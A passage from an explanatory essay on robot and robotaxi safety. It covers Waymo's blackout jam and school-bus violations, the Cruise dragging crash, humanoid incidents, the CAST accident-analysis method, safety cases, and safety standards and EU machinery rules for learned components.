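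Koopman told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once. It did not look to him like a software failure in the cars. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads that rescuers need.

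Waymo responded partly with a software update that gives cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and update its training for emergency workers.

Koopman's description still seems right. Stopping to ask was a sensible choice for each car, and it became dangerous only because hundreds of cars depended on the same staff. A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. The number of staff who are busy at any moment is

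cars × requests per car per minute × minutes per answer

These figures are illustrative, not Waymo's. Suppose each of 1,000 cars requests help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. On average, about eight staff are busy at any time. If a blackout makes each car request help every ten minutes, that number rises to 100.

If only 20 people are on duty, which is still more than twice the normal need, they can answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer only once every 50 minutes. Each car spends about 40 of those minutes waiting, so around 800 cars are stopped in the road at any moment.

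| Situation, with 1,000 cars and one-minute answers | Staff needed |
| --- | --- |
| Normal day | About 8 |
| Blackout | 100 |
| Blackout, but better software removes four in five requests | 20 |
| Blackout, but one answer covers five cars at the same junction | 20 |
| Blackout, but the company parks 800 cars early | 20 |

The company could therefore have prevented the jam with a better policy, a better system for handling requests, or an earlier decision to stop the service. In practice it would need more than 20 people in each case, because requests arrive in bursts. The software update is worthwhile, but it helps only in the kind of emergency it covers. After an earthquake, the cars would send requests about cracked roads and fallen wires. Parking most of the fleet early would help whatever the requests were about, provided the cars could find somewhere safe to stop.

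In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests other ways remote assistance could fail. If the power cut had also disabled the mobile networks, staff could not have reached the cars. A car might also reject every suggestion from staff. Smith labels these possibilities speculation, along with the idea that Waymo may have managed its queue badly. But pictures from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Serving cars in order of arrival would be a poor choice in that situation, because one answer to the car at the front of a jam might free five behind it.

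Remote staff can also make mistakes, and they contributed to some of Waymo's school-bus violations. Adding more staff reduces delays but doesn't make each answer more reliable.

### People who never agreed to take part

Operators and remote staff can learn a robot's rules, but a bystander may not know they exist. In early June 2026, news outlets reported that a humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, had kicked a kindergarten boy in the stomach. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that the boy leaned in close while the robot, a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, was doing a spinning kick. He crouched in pain but reportedly had no serious injury. In March, another G1 had hurt a child when it swung its arm while dancing at a festival.

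The accounts differ on who or what was controlling the robot. Lim describes such shows as sequences of programmed moves. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, reports that the boy's parents said staff were operating the robot and offered no help afterwards. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended".

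If the engineers are right, this is a real version of the tea robot that scalds a hand while meeting all its requirements. Someone asked for a spinning kick and the robot performed one. A more capable robot could check for people first, but a child could still move into range during the kick. At 2 metres per second, a child covers a metre in half a second, so the robot would have to keep at least that much space clear beyond the reach of its leg. It might also fall over if it tried to stop mid-spin. A barrier a few metres away would have been cheaper and more dependable than a better policy.

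Distance also matters for people who know the robot well. In September 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* described a humanoid that was supposed to copy human movements but kicked the remote control away from the engineer. The robot does seem to have malfunctioned. If the remote was also the means of stopping it, the engineer lost the remote when it was most needed.

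Herzberg was a bystander too. The NTSB found that she had crossed illegally and that drugs might have impaired her judgment. The median had signs prohibiting crossing there, but it also had a brick pattern that looked like a path to the road. Three months after the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch in a day, although a nearby concert may have raised the number. A developer should expect some people to cross a road like that. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on, which makes crossing less likely whatever software a car uses.

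### Should designers remove people altogether?

Many engineers would instead conclude from these accidents that the safest design is one that doesn't depend on people, who look at their phones, reach into moving machines and stand too close. NTSB testimony to the US Senate gives this view some support, since it directly linked the large majority of the 36,560 deaths on American roads in 2018 to human error. Waymo's cars have no driver to get drunk or distracted, and they injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

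EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes similar evidence from factories, where research linked an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers to about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers. If the robots caused the whole drop, each one prevented about nine injuries, which seems too many. Workplaces that bought robots were probably changing in other ways as well. Still, a robot could plausibly prevent injuries by taking over a dangerous job.

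Removing people from a job is therefore often a good idea. But robots still need people to repair them, and Layne's figures suggest that much of the remaining danger is in that work. Waymo removed the driver, but its cars still have to drive among bystanders on public streets, and the remote staff it added became a bottleneck during the blackout.

Before the crash, Uber had removed one of the two operators from each test car while its software still needed supervision. If it had also removed the remaining operator and changed nothing else, the car would still have hit Herzberg. A company can safely remove a supervisor only when the rest of the system can handle the mistakes the supervisor used to catch.

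Accident records also make people look worse than they are. They include the operator who missed a hazard, but not the many who noticed one and braked, because no accident followed. Ladkin points out that piloting skill helped to prevent airliner losses that would have counted against the software. To find out whether people make a robot safer overall, a company would have to record their successful interventions as well as their failures.

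It makes more sense to remove people only from the tasks they do badly, such as watching a car that almost never makes a mistake or reaching past a moving robot arm to clear a jam. It makes sense to leave a manager to decide when to take a whole fleet off the road, because a manager can see that the entire city has lost power, while each car detects only the conditions at its own junction. Koopman criticized Waymo for making that decision too late during the blackout.

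## After an accident, correcting the software or the system

After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo updated its cars' software and promised to revise its emergency plans. These responses reflect two ways of learning from a failure. In the first, engineers reproduce the event in a simulator, change the software until the car behaves correctly, retest it and send the new version to the fleet. In the second, investigators ask which controls should have prevented the event, from the sensors up to the managers and regulators, and why none did.

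Correcting the software takes days or weeks, but it mainly protects against events like the one that already happened. Investigating the whole system can reveal weaknesses that would lead to different accidents, but it is slow. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects that investigation to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week in October 2025, and at that rate it would cover 100 to 200 million miles before the findings came out. A company therefore has to correct the software quickly or pause service in any case, and the dispute is about whether that is enough.

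### The steps of CAST

Leveson's method for the second way is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), which applies her STAMP theory to an accident after the fact. Her *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides the work into five parts. Here is roughly what each would involve for the death of Robert Williams at Flat Rock:

1. Collect the basic facts. Investigators identify the loss, the hazard and the constraint that should have held, which at Flat Rock was that no cart moves while someone is in the aisle. They list the events without blaming anyone, and write down the questions these raise.
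2. Draw the control structure. This includes everyone and everything that should have enforced the constraint, such as the lockout, the carts' controls, Ford's supervisors and Litton's training.
3. Examine each part of that structure. Investigators ask what it did, what information it had, and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. Williams, for example, had a parts count he couldn't trust and castings to fetch.
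4. Look for problems in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or pressure to keep production going. Did anyone at Ford tell Litton about the wrong counts, and did both companies know who was responsible for training?
5. Recommend changes, make someone responsible for each, and check later whether they worked.

CAST differs most from a search for the culprit in its third step, where the aim is to explain why Williams decided to enter the rack.

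Ladkin's objection that STAMP can count irrelevant gaps as causes also applies to CAST, since an investigator can find poor communication after almost any accident. CAST's fifth step helps, because fixing an irrelevant weakness should produce no improvement.

### Waymo and the school buses

Texas, like other American states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. A media report of the incident led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, given how far the fleet drives.

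Waymo's engineers were also looking into a rise in such events. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its software had long included features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way.

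This is the kind of unplanned interaction between parts that Leveson describes. Getting out of a bus's way is usually sensible, and the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the new predictions arrived. The software lacked an effective rule giving priority to staying still for the stop arm. Waymo added that priority and installed the correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

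The violations continued. The Austin school district had counted 19 by 20 November, when it told Waymo that five had happened since the company's 5 November letter about the update, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the new software. In one of the 19, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a district letter to regulators cited in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

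The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road for about eight hours each school day until it could guarantee a fix, and Waymo refused. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after the software was in the cars, and reported no collisions. In early December the district also lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed, and the total reached 24 by mid-January.

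On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed.

The fix may also have helped even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. Schools were open for about nine weeks between the broad rollout of the faulty release and 17 November, and for about 35 weeks between then and the query. If the fix had changed nothing, roughly 80% of the incidents would have come after it. If 51% did, the weekly rate fell by nearly three-quarters. This assumes that NHTSA's count covers the whole period and that the cars met buses equally often throughout. The totals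 needed to settle this are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that another car passed a loading bus in Austin on 25 March, so the period without citations covers about 20 school weeks. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses and was recording more than one Waymo violation per school week up to January. At that rate, the cameras would have caught about 25 more violations in those 20 weeks. If the company's statement is complete and the cameras were working as before, something clearly improved after the winter. But the first correction was not enough, and the statement doesn't identify which later change caused the improvement.

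Feedback is worse in other cities. Koopman points out that reports from Atlanta depend on someone catching a robotaxi committing a violation. Los Angeles schools told Education Week (2026) that they had no documented violations around their buses, which could mean that none occurred or that nobody recorded them.

### Are the cars worse than people?

Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars broke the school-bus law perhaps ten times as often as human drivers.

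Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or around 3,700 between the start of the school year and mid-January. Waymo's 24 were about 0.65% of those 3,700. Its cars were therefore worse than the average driver only if they made up less than 0.65% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Koopman's estimate would be right if Waymo's share were around one vehicle in 1,500. That seems possible for a taxi fleet in a large city, but nobody outside the company can check it without knowing how often the cars meet buses. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for that number for every car.

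### A remote worker answers "No"

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes in detail one violation after the fix. At about 7:55 on the clear morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

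The car's first decision was correct, and the agent who was supposed to resolve its uncertainty made the mistake. A better policy would still have helped, since it could have recognised a school bus in daylight without the agent's help. But a system engineer would ask why one wrong answer was enough to let the car proceed. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, or seen other traffic moving and assumed that the signals were off. The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't determine the cause.

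A simple safeguard would be to keep the car stopped after an agent answers "No" if the car's own sensors detect a stop arm, at least until a second agent has looked. This would cause some unnecessary waits behind buses with faulty signals, and it would fail if the sensors missed the arm. Otherwise, one mistaken answer would no longer be enough to release the car.

### Two explanations for the later violations

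One explanation is that Waymo's correction to its driving software was incomplete. The November fix dealt with cars that moved to avoid blocking a bus, but a car could also misread the lights in some conditions. Peña said in early 2026 that Waymo was working with the district to collect data on different lighting patterns (The Verge, 2026). Koopman would expect a system trained end to end to have this trouble, because school buses are fairly rare and a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. More examples and better training could fix it.

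The other explanation is that the company lacked requirements, checks and feedback around the software. On this view, Waymo should have tested any new release with stopped buses, given remote staff a better way to recognise them, and decided beforehand how many violations would justify a pause. The following evidence would help to decide between the two explanations.

| Question | Sign of an incomplete software fix | Sign of missing requirements, checks or feedback |
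| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the car perceive in the later incidents? | It misread the bus or its signals | It recognised them, but another rule or a remote answer took priority |
| How often were remote staff involved? | Rarely | Often |
| How did Waymo test the August release? | With many stopped buses, and it passed | With few or none |
| What ended the violations? | New software alone | New instructions, displays or routes, with the same software |

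In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked for much of this evidence, including video of any remote assistance, the criteria for letting a car proceed, a list of relevant design changes since March 2020, and the procedures that can lead Waymo to ground its fleet. The answers would be much more informative than another count of violations.

The published evidence fits the second explanation better, though it covers only a few incidents in detail. The original fault came from a conflict between two features, and the January violation came from a wrong answer that nothing else checked. Many of the unexplained incidents could be ordinary perception errors, and if so, the case for a better policy would be stronger.

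Waymo has used the wider approach for other dangers. In 2026 it found that its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed, a fault that affected 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). It restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June (Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, 2026). The restriction protected people before anyone knew exactly what was wrong with the software. With the school bus problem, however, Waymo kept driving during school hours while it worked on the fix. Eight hours a day is a lot of service for a taxi company to suspend, but Koopman mentions cheaper options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses.

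### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the human driver fled. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash. Their reports, published in January 2024, made no safety recommendations. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses their evidence to make some.

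The Cruise car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour before it hit the woman. Another driver had caused the first collision, but Koopman argues that a robotaxi should detect an accident developing beside it and respond before somebody lands in its lane. The Cruise car had detected her in the crosswalk ahead and kept going. Better prediction and earlier braking might have prevented the second impact or made it less severe, so this part of the crash is a reason to improve the policy.

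The car stopped after hitting her, then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and was following a rule that the car should pull over to get out of traffic. Her legs were in view of one of its cameras the whole time, but the software did not track them. The car stopped again because it detected a fault in its own movement. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would have investigated before driving on.

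Pulling over after a minor collision is a reasonable rule, but it needed a condition that the car first locate the person it hit, and stay put if it can't. This condition would have protected the woman even though the software misidentified the type of collision. Software that tracked her legs would not have needed the condition, so the accident can also be seen as a failure of perception, but people under cars are hard to see and rare in training data.

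Cruise's dealings with officials were a separate failure. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's staff played a video of the crash but did not describe the dragging aloud, although connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that the staff had set out to deceive them. Because Cruise was paying the firm, that last conclusion calls for caution. In 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report.

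California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November the company recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep them still after a crash like this one. It estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Nobody could confirm the repair by driving, because by the 3/n rule, ruling out even the higher rate would take 30 million miles without a recurrence.

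The update addressed the dragging but did little about the car's approach to the crosswalk. It also could not stop a company from withholding the worst part of a crash from regulators. A CAST analysis would treat the missing information as a failure of feedback, because regulators can't decide whether to restrict a fleet without knowing what its cars did. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

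### One update for the whole fleet

If a software update does fix a fault, every car in a robotaxi fleet benefits, including cars that have never encountered the situation. Human drivers can't be corrected this way. Waymo corrected the software on 3,067 cars in 12 days. Austin's school district put cameras on its buses in 2024 and began fining drivers, and illegal passes fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000. That is a good result for a traffic campaign, but thousands of drivers still pass the buses illegally, and each new driver has to learn the rule.

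A mistake spreads in the same way. The August release spread the school-bus fault to the whole fleet within about a month, and a single update preceded both MK30 drone crashes in Oregon. A shared fault can also go unnoticed for a long time. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that could slow and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads, and the recall covered software dating back to March 2022.

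Companies can limit the damage from a faulty update by giving it to a few cars first, but those cars may not drive far enough to reveal the fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to the school-bus fault over about nine weeks. At two million miles a week, that was one citation for every 1.5 million miles. If Waymo had tried the August release on 5% of its cars for a week, they would have driven 100,000 miles, with about a 6% chance of producing a citation. Reaching a 95% chance would have taken about 45 weeks. Waymo's own monitoring catches incidents that the police never hear about, so the real odds of detecting the fault were better, but a small trial would still mostly reveal faults that occur often.

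Tests with real buses before a release would find this kind of fault faster than waiting for it to appear in traffic. They have limits, as the violations after the four-hour session in Austin showed. If a car stopped correctly in all 100 staged encounters, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The company also needs to be able to go back to the old software quickly. Going back isn't always safe, because the old version may contain a fault that the update corrected.

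American recall rules were written when a repair meant a new part. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it supports further discussion of how they should apply to self-driving software that changes over time. Koopman suggests borrowing from the rules for human drivers, who collect points for violations and can lose their licence. A fleet that runs the same software is in effect one driver, and he thinks a person with dozens of school-bus violations would probably have been banned. Suspending the fleet would take all its robotaxis off the road, including those that replace more dangerous human driving. His proposal also allows for the narrower penalty of barring the fleet from conditions it handles badly. In this case, the cars would have had to stay away from school buses until the company could show that the violations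 had stopped.

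## How the case for safety is put together and judged

A company that wants to run robots near people has to give regulators, customers or insurers a reason to believe the robots are safe. The most thorough way to do this is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The evidence is whatever the company has measured, analysed or proved, and the argument is its reasoning for why that evidence supports the claim.

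A tea robot's maker who offers 10,000 pours without a scald as evidence also has to explain why future pours will resemble them, even when someone reaches for the mug.

### A safety case for a humanoid in a warehouse

Suppose a company wants a humanoid to carry plastic bins from shelves to a conveyor belt, in an aisle that workers also use. Its main claim is that the robot is acceptably safe for this job, with bins of up to 10 kilograms, on a dry and level floor, among trained staff. A hazard analysis such as STPA supplies the smaller claims that have to be true as well. A shortened version might look like this:

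| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the policy's test results add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The moving robot does not hit anyone | Tests of a laser scanner that slows and stops the robot when someone comes near | How often the robot needs the scanner |
| The robot does not fall on anyone | Trials with shoves, slippery patches and power cuts | A great deal, if a trained network keeps it upright |
| The robot does not drop a bin on anyone | Grip tests, a weight limit and a ban on high shelves | How often it drops bins |
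| The robot does not restart while someone clears a jam | A lockout, and checks that workers use it | Nothing |
| Updates do not undo any of this | Repeated tests, incident reports and a rule for stopping the fleet | New results for each version |

For the first claim, say the company promises fewer than one serious collision per million working hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this from the policy's record alone would take three million hours without a collision, or about a year of eight-hour days for 1,000 robots. With a separate scanner, the calculation becomes

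collisions per hour = dangerous moves per hour × share of them the scanner misses

If the policy makes a dangerous move no more than once in 100 hours, and the scanner misses no more than one in 10,000, there is at most one collision per million hours. About 300 hours without a dangerous move would support the first number, and 30,000 test approaches without a miss would support the second. If a dummy on a track entered the scanner's view every ten seconds, those approaches would take three and a half days.

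The multiplication is valid only if the scanner catches the policy's mistakes as reliably as it catches the dummy. A common cause, such as dust on both the cameras and the scanner, would make that assumption false, and neither set of tests rules it out. A better policy would still help, because if it made a dangerous move only once in 1,000 hours, the scanner could be allowed to miss one in 1,000.

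The scanner provides much less support for the claim about falling. The company has to either show that the robot can lower itself to the ground safely or keep people farther away than the robot can reach when it falls. If a trained network controls the robot's balance, as in Figure's robot, evidence about that network becomes central to the safety case.

A narrow claim is easier to support than a broad one. Exponent (2026), the engineering firm that reconstructed the Cruise crash, advises developers of physical AI that a less automated machine with a narrower role may be more practical than one that needs more evidence. It also recommends telling users about limits such as wet floors or untrained staff. In the warehouse, the company can do much less testing if it limits its claim to a "dry and level floor", but someone must then keep the robot away from spills.

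### The problem of confirmation bias

In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from around 2011, Leveson argues that confirmation bias is the reason nobody should certify a system on the basis of an argument that it is safe. People who set out to prove a system safe focus on evidence that supports their case, and they can always find some. In the warehouse, an engineer who needs 300 hours without a dangerous move may see the robot swing a bin close to a worker in hour 212, decide that the worker was standing in the wrong place, and not count the move as dangerous.

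Leveson adds that there is almost no evidence that safety cases are effective, and that most of the safety cases she has seen in the safety literature are incorrect. Her example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. She writes that the investigation mainly blamed the accident on the use of safety cases.

Her slides also describe a different kind of rule, the American military standard MIL-STD-882. It requires developers, throughout the system's life, to find hazards, remove or control them, and record what they did. A reviewer can then check the work on each hazard without accepting an overall argument.

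The Nimrod review supports a milder conclusion than Leveson's. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led it, condemned the aircraft's safety case as careless work but recommended keeping the method, with shorter and clearer documents. Dropping the written argument would not remove the bias, because a reviewer who decides that a developer has "controlled" a hazard is also judging whether the evidence is good enough, and may never write down why. A written argument gives a sceptic particular steps to attack, and a company could pay outsiders to look for ways each claim might be false.

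It also matters when the company starts the safety case, because a case written after the robot is finished can only defend the design. If the company starts early, engineers may notice that they have no good argument that the robot won't fall, and give it a wider base. Leveson complains in the same slides that safety work often starts too late, so she and the defenders of safety cases agree on this. Her complaint about the lack of evidence is harder to answer. A comparison of accident rates at similar companies with and without safety cases would be more convincing than anything either side has offered.

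### What each standard covers

Functional safety standards deal mainly with faults. Feng and colleagues explain that these standards aim to prevent harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and ISO 13849 applies similar principles to machine controls. Engineers list the safety functions, such as stopping the robot when someone comes near, and give each a safety integrity level, which limits how often it may fail. For functions in frequent or continuous use, level 1 of IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level, up to level 4, is ten times stricter.

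Engineers can estimate such rates for relays and scanners because manufacturers know how often these parts break, but a network can mistake a forearm for a tool without anything having broken. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards like this, where a system works as designed but performs badly in some situations. Developers search for the conditions that cause trouble, such as low sun, then improve the system or restrict where it operates. Exponent recommends using this approach for robots too, and treats problems specific to AI, such as biased data and variable behaviour, as a further group of risks.

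UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for autonomous products. It requires a safety case but does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark for road tests. Koopman led its drafting.

Sharif (2026), whose company 3Laws sells robot safety software, complains in *Rethinking robotic safety* that ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, is still organised around the robot cell after its 2025 revision. A robot cell is a fenced or otherwise bounded workspace. A companion document to the standard, ISO/TS 15066, lists how much force and pressure different parts of the body can take from a robot that shares a workspace with people.

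| Standard | What the developer has to show | Side of the dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 | The safety functions work when people need them | Reliable parts, but in the safeguards more than in the policy |
| ISO 21448 | The system is acceptably safe even when nothing is faulty | Both, since the remedy may be better perception or a restriction on use |
| UL 4600 | The whole argument for safety holds | System safety engineering |
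| ISO 10218 | The robot and its installation protect people | System safety engineering |

Leveson's criticism of reliability engineering applies least to simple safeguards. In her slides, she accepts that reliability engineering can make relatively simple electromechanical systems safer if broken parts cause most of their accidents. This roughly describes a scanner wired to a brake, but not a humanoid that decides where to put a kettle.

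### Standards for legged robots

A proposal for a new standard, on the website of the British standards body BSI, explains why existing standards do not fully cover humanoids that work in factories. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance actively. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial settings.

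The new standard will be ISO 25785-1. It was still a working draft in January 2026, when Sharif used it to argue that legged robots were arriving faster than the rules for them. By June it had become a committee draft, which still has to pass an international vote. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the scope to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator entirely controls. The humanoid that kicked a boy at an amusement park would fall outside it because of the setting, and perhaps because of the remote control. A later second part will cover how to install such robots for a particular job.

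ISO 13482 covers robots in homes, and its current edition dates from 2014. ISO's *Robotics* (2024) is a draft revision of the standard, for personal and commercial settings. The formal consultation closed in November 2024, but ISO had not published the new edition by April 2026.

In August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, on subjects that include testing, safety and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Many robots could be at work before those standards exist, because a programme the ministry helped to launch in June aims for regular use in selected settings by the end of 2026, with the capacity to deploy on the scale of 10,000 robots.

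### Safety functions that learn

ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes by whether existing functional safety methods can handle it fully, only with additional measures, or not at all. A network that recognises people in camera images would be in the second class at best. The report contains only guidance, and ISO and IEC planned to follow it with a technical specification, TS 22440, that would set requirements.

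The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Under its rule on AI, as summarised in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. If such a system is built into a machine, the compulsory assessment covers only that system. A humanoid with a learned policy and a conventional scanner would not need an outside assessment under this rule. If a learned camera system decided when the robot must stop, that system probably would need one.

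The uncertainty comes from the word "self-evolving", which the Regulation does not define. Most trained networks stop learning before installation. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, thinks the rule covers these frozen networks too, because their behaviour came from training. But Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties, so one could argue that a frozen network has only the first. The broad reading is good for Intertek's business, but it also makes more sense for safety, because a network that overlooks gloved hands will still overlook them after it is frozen. An official guide may settle the matter, but the European Commission had released only draft chapters, whose content could still change, according to IBF Solutions.

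The law changed again in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of the main high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's provisions, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. Most of these provisions concern the organisation around a model more than the model itself.

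Before this change, Perlo and colleagues had called the overlap between the two laws confusing. Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the change leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards for up to two years. But the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028, so keeping machinery under the Act would have brought those rules sooner only if lawmakers had also kept the earlier date.

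Ståhl and Romani's stronger objection is that nobody yet knows exactly what the replacement requirements will contain. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use the official standards for the AI Act to show that they comply, but this is little help so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, counts only one such standard for high-risk AI, and it concerns quality management.

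The Omnibus also redefined which AI counts as a safety component. Under its preamble, AI meant solely for automation or convenience performs no safety function, and a policy that carries bins seems to fit that description. But the definition also includes any component whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people, so a network that keeps a heavy humanoid upright should count. It is less clear whether the definition covers a policy that behaves exactly as trained and puts a soft toy on a hot stove. This is the kind of accident Leveson describes, in which it is hard to name a part that failed.

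### Keeping the policy outside the safety function

Many of these difficulties disappear if the learned policy performs no safety function, because only the conventional equipment that slows or stops the robot then has to meet the strictest requirements. Sharif recommends a version of this design with a "deterministic safety kernel", a small piece of software that always responds to the same input in the same way and behaves predictably even when the AI's perception fails.

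In the warehouse, the company could then install a new policy and still rely on the results of the 30,000 test approaches, as long as the new policy did not make dangerous moves more often or take the robot into places where the scanner works badly.

The design fails when the safety function has to recognise people. Ståhl and Romani give the invented example of a forklift with an AI system that brakes before collisions. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the AI does not recognise a person, and the driver has to brake. Because there is no record, nobody can find out afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. A conventional scanner would have detected an object, but a forklift has to work within centimetres of boxes and could not pick up pallets if it stopped for every object.

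How much evidence a learned recogniser needs depends on what it is allowed to do. If a conventional limit always applies and the recogniser can only slow the machine further, its mistakes leave people no worse off than they would be without it, as long as nobody comes to rely on it. The forklift's system is like this while the driver stays alert. But if the machine is allowed to go faster or come closer when the recogniser reports that nobody is there, a single missed person can be fatal. The recogniser is then the safety function, and its developer needs evidence as strong as the evidence for a scanner. A predictable kernel does not help much in that case, because it will still act on a wrong report.

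A home robot often needs the second kind of permission. To help someone out of bed, it has to press hard on their back. Conventional software can cap the force, but it can't determine whether the person wants to get up or has a broken rib. The company can restrict the robot to tasks that don't need such judgements, or build a safety case for the learned part. Restricting the tasks is the better choice for now, although it rules out some of the work people most want these robots to do.

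The rules can also discourage manufacturers from adding useful monitors. Intertek concludes that the stricter requirements would generally apply to a factory monitor that uses a trained network to look for abnormal behaviour. The European Commission likewise counts AI that supervises a safety component in real time as performing a safety function. A manufacturer that adds such a monitor to a well-guarded robot may therefore face more work than a competitor that leaves it out, even if the monitor can only make the robot stop sooner. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for less evidence when an AI component cannot relax a limit.

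Sharif would also replace some expensive safety-rated parts with groups of cheaper sensors of different kinds, and test each group as a whole. This could work well if the sensors fail independently, which the developer would have to measure.

### What researchers and companies do

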